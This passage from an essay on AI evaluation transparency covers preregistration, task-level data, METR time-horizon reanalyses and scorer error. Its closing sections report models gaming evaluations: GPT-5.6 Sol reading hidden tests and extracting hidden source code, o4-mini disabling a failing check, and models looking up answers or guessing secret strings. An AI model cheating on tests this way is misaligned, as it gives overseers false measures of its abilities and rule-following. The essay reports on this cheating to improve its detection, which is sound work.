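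There is little direct evidence that developers have hidden bad safety results, but outsiders often can't tell whether they have. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, reviewed recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very limited information about why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported, or whether they ran others without reporting them.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a reported number that changes. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage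 points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. Some other changes favoured a competitor's models, so the episode doesn't prove that OpenAI picked flattering results.

Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better scores. They also noted that the system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. The difference between the two rates would be about two answers on a test of about 100 items, which chance could easily explain, but 44 answers on a test of 2,000, which it could hardly explain.

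Developers may also test a different version of the model from the one they release. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during training. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who said that rapid progress meant writing more system cards, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. But a weaker checkpoint can pass a test for dangerous capabilities that the released model would fail.

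xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) at least discloses that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint", though a reader still can't tell what changed afterwards. With GPT-5.4 Pro, the system card published at release covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post from 2026, found no public safety evaluations of Pro and acknowledged that OpenAI might have done some internally.

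A model's name can also cover more than one version. In August 2026, ChatGPT users received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while an OpenAI coding product still ran the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* distinguishes the two by month, which lets readers match a result to a version. Such labelling seems unusual. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish quantitative safety results, but that no public mechanism linked those results to the version customers use.

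Selection can also happen during training. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of its Claude 4 models and used the results to guide training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, discussing the Claude 4 system card, raises the concern that the released model might therefore be a "lucky roll" that passed these particular tests but would often fail similar ones.

Two of the card's co-authors replied in the same thread. One said that they hadn't trained the model hard against their alignment assessment, and that their methods changed along the way. The other said the actual rule was to continue until they were reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. He added that they had done informal experiments too loose to publish as evidence of safety. This is a credible account of careful work, but an outsider can't calculate a likelihood from it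 without knowing which snapshots and tests there were.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change what they report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a system card, introduces safety tests with longer, changing conversations, partly because earlier tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The new tests also check every answer in a conversation, while the usual ones score only the final answer. Without results from both kinds of test on the same model, a reader can't tell how much of a change in the score comes from the new tests.

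Other omissions are harder to justify. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and found that the company had stopped disclosing some details about test data that had leaked into training. It also found that Anthropic did report several declines in safety, but beneath a reassuring headline. Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more about leaked test data than OpenAI or Google.

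### Test logs and preregistration

The simplest remedy is a log of every test the developer begins. Each entry would give the date, the model version, the prompt set-up, the planned number of runs and the result, or the reason there isn't one. The developer has to create the entry before getting the result, or it could leave out tests that go badly. With this log, a reader could see that "2 in 50" was the lowest of ten counts and use the correct likelihood.

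Preregistration goes further by requiring a dated plan before the test. The plan should name the one primary analysis that will decide whether the claim holds. For the invented test, it could specify 50 runs with one prompt set-up on the release version, a p-value cut-off of 0.05 for testing against a rate of 10%, and a rule for crashed runs. Under that plan, the developer could claim a rate below 10% only if 0 or 1 runs were harmful, so a result of 2 in 50 would not support the claim. The developer could still report other analyses, but readers would know that they were secondary.

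The plan should also list the other comparisons the developer intends to make, and the report should give the results of all of them. Readers can then choose their own correction for multiple tests or apply none.

Carro and colleagues propose a procedure in which evaluators preregister the goals, design and plan of an AI evaluation. It is modelled partly on medicine, where most jurisdictions require drug researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance. Evaluators may change the plan later if they document and justify the change.

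*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models in their studies preregister an analysis for an unreleased model, so they can't already have its outputs. The plan must specify the prompts, the rules for interpreting the model's answers, which future models qualify, and how many invalid answers would make the researchers switch to another model. This works less well for developers, who can use their own models long before release. They would have to file the plan before the version to be tested finished training.

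*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, registered its protocol on a public website and lists its departures from the plan in a separate section. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), another study of AI evaluation, froze its plan, recorded the time to the minute, and published a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A ledger records each later change. For one experiment, the plan distinguishes three training runs done before the freeze from ten added afterwards.

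A developer can publish the hash of a confidential plan and reveal the plan later. The hash shows that the plan existed when the hash was published, but not that it was the only plan. A developer could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, so someone outside the company needs to count the plans.

Preregistration still seems to be rare in AI. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding request for a preregistration tool, reports that the preregistration field in a database called Evaluation Cards was empty for all 635 benchmarks checked. The applicant has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, and the field may be empty only because nobody entered the information. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) treats linking to preregistrations as future work, to be done once preregistration systems exist.

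### Testing that nobody can plan

Much safety testing is exploratory. Testers notice something odd and try variations to investigate it. One of the Claude 4 co-authors who replied to nostalgebraist said that his team had learned a great deal from improvised prompts and small tests, in part because they eased the worry that a model might recognise a standard test. Requiring a plan in advance for each of these tests would prevent useful work. Predictive modelling raises a similar problem, because researchers often try many kinds of model to see what works. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* calls it "needlessly restrictive" to make them choose the kind in advance.

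Even when testers can't plan their attempts in advance, software can save the time, model version, prompt and output of each one. If the attempts suggest a claim about a rate, the team can then write a plan and test the claim on fresh runs.

A reader needs the log more for some claims than for others. One transcript of a model deleting files it was told not to touch shows that the model can do this, however many attempts came before. But a reader has to know about all the attempts to conclude that the behaviour is rare, or that a team looked hard and found nothing.

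Cost is another objection. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model a planner who decides which studies to publish and researchers who decide whether to do them. The planner can prevent manipulation by requiring preregistered experiments, but if experiments are expensive, the planner has to reward researchers by publishing more of their results, including some that don't deserve the attention. It can then be better to accept cheaper studies that researchers might have manipulated.

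This is a good reason not to require every small evaluation group to run a large preregistered study. It is a weaker argument against requiring logs, because the expense in the model comes from running the experiment. A developer that has already paid for 500 runs can record all ten counts at almost no extra cost.

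## Task-level data and analysis code

Task-level data is a table with the outcome of every run, labelled by task, model version and settings. Readers can use it to check an assumption behind most of the calculations so far, that the runs are independent and share one harmful-action rate. They can't check this from a complete log of counts, such as 2 harmful runs in 50 with one set-up and 9 in 50 with another, because it doesn't show which tasks the harmful runs came from. If the developer also publishes its analysis code, the program that turns the table into the reported numbers, readers can see which choices the developer made in the analysis.

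### What a count leaves out

A reader who doubts the statistical model has to doubt the likelihood too. Let y be the full record of the 50 runs and t the number of harmful ones. If the runs are independent and share the rate θ, the probability of the record is a product of two factors:

p(y | θ) = p(t | θ) × p(y | t)

With 2 harmful runs, this is

θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸ = [1225 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸] × [1/1225]

The first factor is the probability of getting 2 harmful runs, and a reader can use it to estimate θ. The second is the probability that the harmful runs occupy these two places out of the 1,225 possible pairs. This second factor doesn't contain θ, so the count is a sufficient statistic, and a reader who trusts the model can ignore the arrangement.

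A reader who doesn't trust the model needs the second factor to check it. If the runs are independent and have the same rate, all 1,225 arrangements are equally probable, whatever that rate is. The reader can compare this prediction with the arrangement that occurred. The statistician George Box similarly divided a Bayesian model in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), using one part to estimate unknown quantities and the other to criticise the model.

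A developer who publishes only the count therefore withholds the data that could show its statistical model to be wrong. Suppose it ran ten tasks five times each and reported 5 harmful runs in 50. The five harmful runs could have come from five different tasks, or they could be all five runs of a single task. If the runs were independent, the chance of all five falling on one task would be 10 in 2,118,760, or about 1 in 200,000. Anyone who had the task labels would reject the model in the second case, but the count and its likelihood function are the same in both.

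### Both harmful actions on one task

Suppose the developer's 50 runs were ten tasks attempted five times each, and both harmful actions occurred on the same task. The 50 runs form 1,225 possible pairs, of which 100 (10 per task) fall within a single task. Two harmful runs placed at random would therefore share a task about 8% of the time, so this overlap is only weak evidence against independence.

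But a reader has other reasons to expect runs of the same task to resemble one another. As described earlier, repeated attempts in METR's records usually end the same way. A Q&A section in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

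To allow for this, a reader can treat the ten tasks, rather than the 50 runs, as the units of analysis. The harmful-action rate is 40% on one task and zero on the other nine. The average is still 4%, but the standard deviation of the ten rates is 12.6 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 2.8 points if the runs were independent. The 50 runs are therefore only as informative as 24 independent ones. The upper end of the approximate 95% interval rises from 9.4% to 11.8%, which is above the developer's 10% limit.

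If the harmful actions had occurred on two different tasks, the same calculation would give a standard error of 2.7 points. Both cases would be reported as "2 of 50". With only ten tasks, and harm on only one of them, the 4.0-point figure is a rough estimate.

Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends this kind of correction in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and he advises evaluators to account for this grouping when calculating standard errors. He found that corrected standard errors on some popular benchmarks were more than three times as large as uncorrected ones.

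Readers who prefer likelihood-based methods can write a new likelihood. Nguyen and Fithian do this for METR's data by letting the success rate vary around its predicted value, so that repeated attempts by one AI at one task have a correlation ρ. The same idea works for the 50 runs. Suppose each task's harmful-action rate is drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean θ, and that the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5.

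Under this model, a task has a 91.2% chance of producing no harmful runs in five if the average rate is 4%, and a 79.0% chance if it is 10%. Nine tasks with no harmful runs favour 4% by 3.6 to 1. The chance of exactly two harmful runs on a task is 1.9% at an average rate of 4% and 4.5% at 10%, so the tenth task favours 10% by 2.4 to 1. The ten tasks together favour 4% by only 1.5 to 1, instead of the 3.5 to 1 that independent runs would give. If the two harmful runs had been on different tasks, the data would have favoured 10% by 1.5 to 1. The count of harmful runs is no longer sufficient, because which rate the data favour also depends on the task labels.

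The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and ten tasks are too few to estimate it well. But a reader with the labels can try several values and see how much the conclusion changes.

### Fixed tasks or a wider population

The right standard error also depends on whether the claim concerns these ten tasks or the many similar tasks the developer could have chosen, and the usual 2.8 points is wrong in both cases. For the ten tasks alone, the only uncertainty is how they would turn out if the developer ran them again. Nine showed no variation, and the standard error is about 2.4 points. For the wider population, it is the 4.0 points calculated above.

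NIST calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), compares ways of estimating them for 22 language models on three benchmarks. A common method averages the scores on all questions and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. According to NIST's summary, this method gives valid confidence intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population of questions.

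Keller and colleagues also fit generalised linear mixed models. These estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI, and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. These models give narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than the simpler methods but require more assumptions, some of which an analyst can check with the same data.

Mixed models can also reveal patterns that an average hides. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One set asks about simple tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The AI models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions differed more from one another. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard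 the questions were for AI. Either different questions are hard for people and AI, or the labels are inaccurate even for people.

NIST asks evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions, but it does not recommend one method for every evaluation. An outsider who wants to try different assumptions needs the score for each question. Measuring consistency also requires the score for each repeated attempt.

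### METR's public data

METR's time horizons are among the most heavily reanalysed results in AI evaluation. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and published the code for their figures. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and put the data for both versions in a public repository.

The tasks in the table that Nguyen and Fithian used belong to 79 families of similar tasks, so an outsider can also check whether results cluster by family. METR has published only 34 of the 228 tasks, about 15%, but a reader can refit the statistical model without seeing the prompts.

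Even a simple count from the table can be informative. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) found that only 14 tasks in METR's original set had estimated lengths between 1 and 4 hours. The time horizons of the leading models in 2025 fell in that range, so much of the apparent progress that year depended on those 14 tasks.

Task-level data also make comparisons more sensitive, because an analyst can compare two results on the same task. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, it ran five AI models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. METR compared the scores of one model, OpenAI's o3, task by task and found that they were significantly higher with the old software. A reader with only o3's overall time horizons would see no evidence of a difference. They were 94 minutes with the old software (95% interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the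 new (39 to 150), and the intervals overlap almost completely. Much of the uncertainty in both intervals comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same in both tests.

### Moss's reanalysis

In February 2026, Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a different statistical model to METR's data. METR works in two stages. It first fits a separate curve for each AI to estimate its time horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons over time. Moss estimated everything together with an item response model, a type of model that psychologists use to score exams when some questions are harder than others. For each attempt,

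log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

where p is the chance of success and a measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount, since two tasks of the same length can be unequally hard. Moss found that this random variation is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

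Moss then tried four curves for the growth of ability over time. Linear growth in ability makes time horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic curve makes them grow faster than exponentially, the power law can be faster or slower, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well, but they give very different forecasts. The table shows the average predicted dates for an AI to reach a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with an AI that can fully automate coding.

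| Shape of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 were also available and would probably rule out some of these shapes. Moss added the older results, but the four shapes still fitted about equally well. METR reports that exponential growth in the horizons fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. That comparison doesn't settle which shape is right, because Moss's curves bend more gently than METR's alternatives.

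An outsider with only METR's chart could also draw several curves through the points. With the runs, Moss could also include uncertainty about each AI's ability and each task's difficulty in the forecasts, but warns that the resulting intervals are still too narrow because they treat the human times as exact.

### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Moss's second claim was that METR's headline numbers for the time horizon at 80% success were about ten times too high. The argument depends on what "80% success" means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Under what Moss calls the "typical" definition, an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length. Under the "marginal" definition, the AI's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%.

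In Moss's model, difficulty varies continuously around the average for each task length, but a simpler invented case shows the effect. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or odds of 4 to 1, and that half the tasks of that length are harder and divide the odds by 20, while the other half are easier and multiply them by 20. The AI then succeeds on 17% of the hard tasks and 99% of the easy ones, for an average of 58%. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because success rates can't exceed 100%. If the chance on a task of average difficulty is 50% instead, the rates are 5% and 95%, which still average 50%.

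Moss argued that the marginal definition matters more in practice, because a user doesn't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes under the typical definition and 0.8 minutes under the marginal one.

Kwa agreed that the marginal definition was the right goal but said METR's method was already closer to it. When METR fits its curve, the results for one-hour tasks include every attempt at every task of that length, easy or hard. METR never calculates an average difficulty, so it couldn't have produced the typical figure. For a recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes and marginal horizon of 5 minutes.

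Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explained that if some short tasks are unusually hard and some long ones unusually easy, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. This flattens METR's fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon without a separate term for difficulty. Moss withdrew the statement that METR calculates the typical horizon but wasn't convinced that it calculates the marginal one.

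Kwa and Barry have the better argument on this point. A curve fitted to all the attempts at each length estimates the average success rate, even if its shape is too rigid for the estimate to be accurate. Moss's low figure therefore needs another explanation, and Barry offered one after looking at the public data and Moss's code. Barry had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice METR's rather than far below them.

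The likely reason was how Moss and Barry treated the human times. METR's table marks whether each time comes from people who completed the task or from an estimate. Moss used both kinds together, so an error in an estimated time looked like a difference in difficulty. That increased the apparent spread and lowered the marginal horizon. Barry treated the two kinds separately and defined the horizon only for tasks that people had completed. Moss agreed that this could account for the difference.

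Moss needed the task-level table to fit the model, and Barry needed it to trace a large disagreement to the treatment of one column.

### The missing human times

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. If several succeed at a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times. The table available to Moss contained this average but not the individual times. Moss called this an important gap, because times of 55 and 65 minutes give a more reliable average than times of 20 minutes and 3 hours, although both averages are about an hour.

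Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of the tasks, and METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer.

METR's staff could use the individual attempts, and in March 2026 METR published Barry's study of how analysis choices affect time horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated times within a factor of 4. Errors this large probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. That would raise the 50% horizons of the strongest AIs.

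To estimate how much errors in the task lengths affect the horizons, Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggested that correcting for the errors would lower the 50% horizon from METR's standard model by 25% to 40%. Barry warned against relying on these figures. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

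Barry also published the estimated size of the errors. An outsider who knows how many people completed each task can use this estimate in a new analysis without the individual times. Publishing the estimate is a reasonable fallback if a developer can't release the human records, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the errors are larger for some kinds of task than for others.

It also doesn't help someone who disagrees with how METR handled the attempts. In a January 2026 note, Kwa estimated that using an arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make the average human times about 25% longer. METR also left out failed attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If someone worked on a task for 6 hours and gave up, an analyst could instead treat that as evidence that the task takes more than 6 hours. METR acknowledges in the note that this would increase the measured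 task lengths. An outsider would need the failed attempts and their durations to do the calculation.

METR may have published every person's time since Moss's post, but this is unconfirmed. Its results page, which lists its latest update as May 2026, links to raw data, and in October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian described a table with one human time per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post by another outsider, uses METR's human data to find the task length at which an AI becomes less reliable than people. That comparison seems to require knowing which human attempts succeeded, so at least some of that data was available outside METR.

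### What the code adds

Task-level data let an outsider calculate a new result, but not necessarily find out how the developer got the old one. METR's correction of March 2026 shows why the difference matters. For each AI, METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It should choose the values that make the observed results most probable. But until 3 March 2026, METR's program also subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it was maximising, a technique called regularisation. Analysts often use it to prevent extreme estimates, but METR considers its use here a mistake.

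The penalty made every curve flatter than the data warranted. For strong AIs, which succeed on most of the available tasks, a flatter curve crosses the 50% success mark at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier ones.

The effect on the 80% horizon comes from the formula

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and one sixteenth of it when β is 0.5. The penalty reduced β, so it generally made the 80% horizons too short.

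A description such as "logistic regression on the logarithm of human time" fits both the wrong and the corrected version of the analysis. Someone with the data who fitted the curve without a penalty would have got different numbers from the published ones, but might have attributed the difference to the weights or the choice of runs. With the code, they could have seen the penalty and its strength. But public code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. METR published code for its figures in 2025, but the penalty remained until the following March.

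METR's program also weights each task. It divides the weight by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones. Removing these weights changes the results by less than 10%, which an outsider could check by modifying the program and running it once.

The choice of tasks matters more for some AIs than for others. When Barry excluded the public tasks, which might have leaked into training data, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the difference came from four of the 228 tasks, all in machine learning, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this type of problem.

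Barry also used the program to show that the statistical model behaves strangely, in a way that can't be seen in a chart of time horizons. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes, and the fitted curve had to be flat enough to allow for these failures. Barry changed the data so that the AI had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its performance was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to be so flat. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

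The reasonable alternative curves that Barry tried changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the resulting estimates were within METR's existing confidence intervals, which are very wide. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistical model.

A different model doesn't always overturn a result. Nguyen and Fithian tested their model by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results for the rest. Its average prediction errors were smaller than those of METR's single-slope version on all 12 measures they used, but for most individual AIs the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

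They also found that the ability scores in their model, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. They suggest that METR's numbers may measure AI ability well even where they are inaccurate as lengths of human work. The reanalysis is therefore somewhat reassuring about relative progress, but readers should be more careful when using the horizons to judge which tasks an AI can do.

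Sometimes a result depends on what is averaged. METR also studied whether AI tools speed up experienced software developers, and published data on the 246 issues they worked on. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses these data to reproduce METR's finding that developers took 19% longer with AI, but another way of averaging gives 24%. Averaging the ratios between times counts short and long issues equally, while taking the ratio of the average times gives long issues more weight. Without an adjustment for chance differences between the two groups of issues, the slowdown is 34%. Lijo also calculated that the tools could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. The data can't determine the exact share because each developer did each issue only once.

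### Reanalysis in medicine and psychology

In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals with a full data sharing policy*, Naudet and colleagues (2018) sought data from 37 clinical trials published in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both required authors to share data. They could get usable data for only 17. Of those 17, they reproduced the main results of 14 and found errors in two that did not change the conclusions. They couldn't repeat the analysis of the remaining trial because the published methods lacked detail.

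This is mostly good news for the trials with data, although authors who share data may be more careful than those who don't. The 20 trials without data show the risk of policies that promise access on request, since a developer could make the same promise about an AI evaluation and then fail to answer. Analysis code would have helped with the trial that had too little detail.

Analysts may disagree even when they have the same complete data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). The teams had chosen different statistical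 models and adjusted for different factors, such as a player's position.

The more recent project by Aczel and colleagues, described at the start, found similar disagreement across 100 studies. If a developer withheld task-level data to avoid endless dispute, its own analysts' choices would still affect the answer just as much, but readers would have no way to know. When the code is available too, readers can change one choice at a time and see which one causes the disagreement, as Barry did with the human times in Moss's model.

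## Transcripts, scoring rules and test protocols

The analysts who disagreed about METR's curves and weights all used the same column of successes and failures. Changing the statistical model cannot show whether that column is right, because a run with a harmful action that the scorer missed has the same entry as a harmless run. Outsiders need the transcript to find the mistake, and they also need the scoring rules and the test protocol to judge whether the action should count.

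### What scorer errors do to a rate

A scorer's sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs that it marks as harmless. If θ is the true harmful-action rate, the rate that the scorer reports on average is

q = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term comes from the harmful runs that the scorer catches and the second from false alarms. Solving for θ gives

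θ = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The scorer flagged 2 of the developer's 50 runs as harmful, or 4%. If it catches 70% of harmful runs and raises no false alarms, the estimated true rate is 0.04/0.70, or about 5.7%. If it also flags 2% of harmless runs, the estimate is (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or about 2.9%. Both estimates are based on the same 50 scores, so outsiders can't choose between them without knowing the scorer's error rates.

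Scorer errors also weaken the evidence. If the scorer misses 30% of harmful actions, the likelihood ratio favouring a harmful-action rate of 4% over one of 10% falls from 3.5 to 1.3, and the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate rises from 13.7% to 19.6%.

To use the formula, a reader needs the scorer's error rates, which testers can estimate only by checking its output against careful human reading. A small check leaves these rates very uncertain. If the scorer catches seven of ten runs known to be harmful, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is 35% to 93%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 4.3% to 11.5%, even before allowing for chance in the 50 runs. Reading a few of the developer's transcripts may also miss the scorer's errors. If the scorer missed one harmful run among the 48 it marked as harmless, a random sample of ten of those 48 would include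 that run only 21% of the time.

An outsider could read all 48 transcripts, but large evaluations produce too much text for this. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test of nine models on 71 hacking tasks with ten attempts each, which produced 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. Testers therefore often use an AI model as the scorer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether a model's answer agrees with its written reasoning, tried three AI scorers and found the choice "consequential". It then used a single scorer for every model under test so that all the measurements were on the same scale. This makes comparisons fairer, but the scorer may still detect one model's harmful actions more easily than another's.

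### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got results that differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

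METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving those runs out gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose an AI makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. Without cheating, it completes 6 and fails 6, and it cheats on the other 8. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the analyst drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, could therefore be shorter than, equal to or longer than the length of these tasks.

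Each rule makes an assumption about what the AI would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting runs with cheating as failures assumes that it would have failed them all, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Dropping them assumes that it would have done about as well as it did on similar tasks where it was honest, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

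An outsider could calculate all three figures from a task-level table that marks the cheating runs. Choosing among them would also require the transcripts of those runs, which might show how far the model had got with an honest solution before it cheated. Transcripts of the other runs are needed too, because METR counts any successful cheating it didn't detect as a real success, and such cases would make even 11.3 hours too high. The outsider would also need the exact instructions, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and it is harsh to fail a model for a shortcut the instructions seemed to allow. The best evidence would come from fixing the loopholes and running the tasks again, but that requires access to the tasks and the model.

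METR's usual rule is the most sensible of the three for measuring skill at software work, since finding the answer in a hidden file shows little about whether a model could write the program. But if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks where it cheated, the rule understates its ability, so a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities shouldn't treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit.

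METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers need those scores too to check that conclusion. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. According to METR, the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information.

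### Searching transcripts for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a tool to look for cheating in test results it had already collected (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The tool gives each transcript to several AI reviewers, together with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each reviewer reports any cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the messages where it occurs. CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating that it reported.

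Most of the successful cheating CAISI found was too rare to change the scores much. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string. GPT-5 solved puzzles by finding the answer online in three instances, and o3 in one. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, agents must fix real faults in public software. Out of 498 tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the code in two, and o4-mini passed the tests in five without properly fixing the fault, once by disabling the check that had failed. Removing those five passes would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point.

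The problem was more widespread on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. Several models produced the required effect on a server without using the intended flaw, and some tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. In a table of scores, these attempts look like ordinary failures. They matter for a claim that the model follows rules, though not for a claim about hacking skill.

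CAISI warns that the tool can miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar monitor in 2026 and tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found. That test can't show how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that nobody has recognised yet. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in its published results. Outsiders would need the transcripts to check this.

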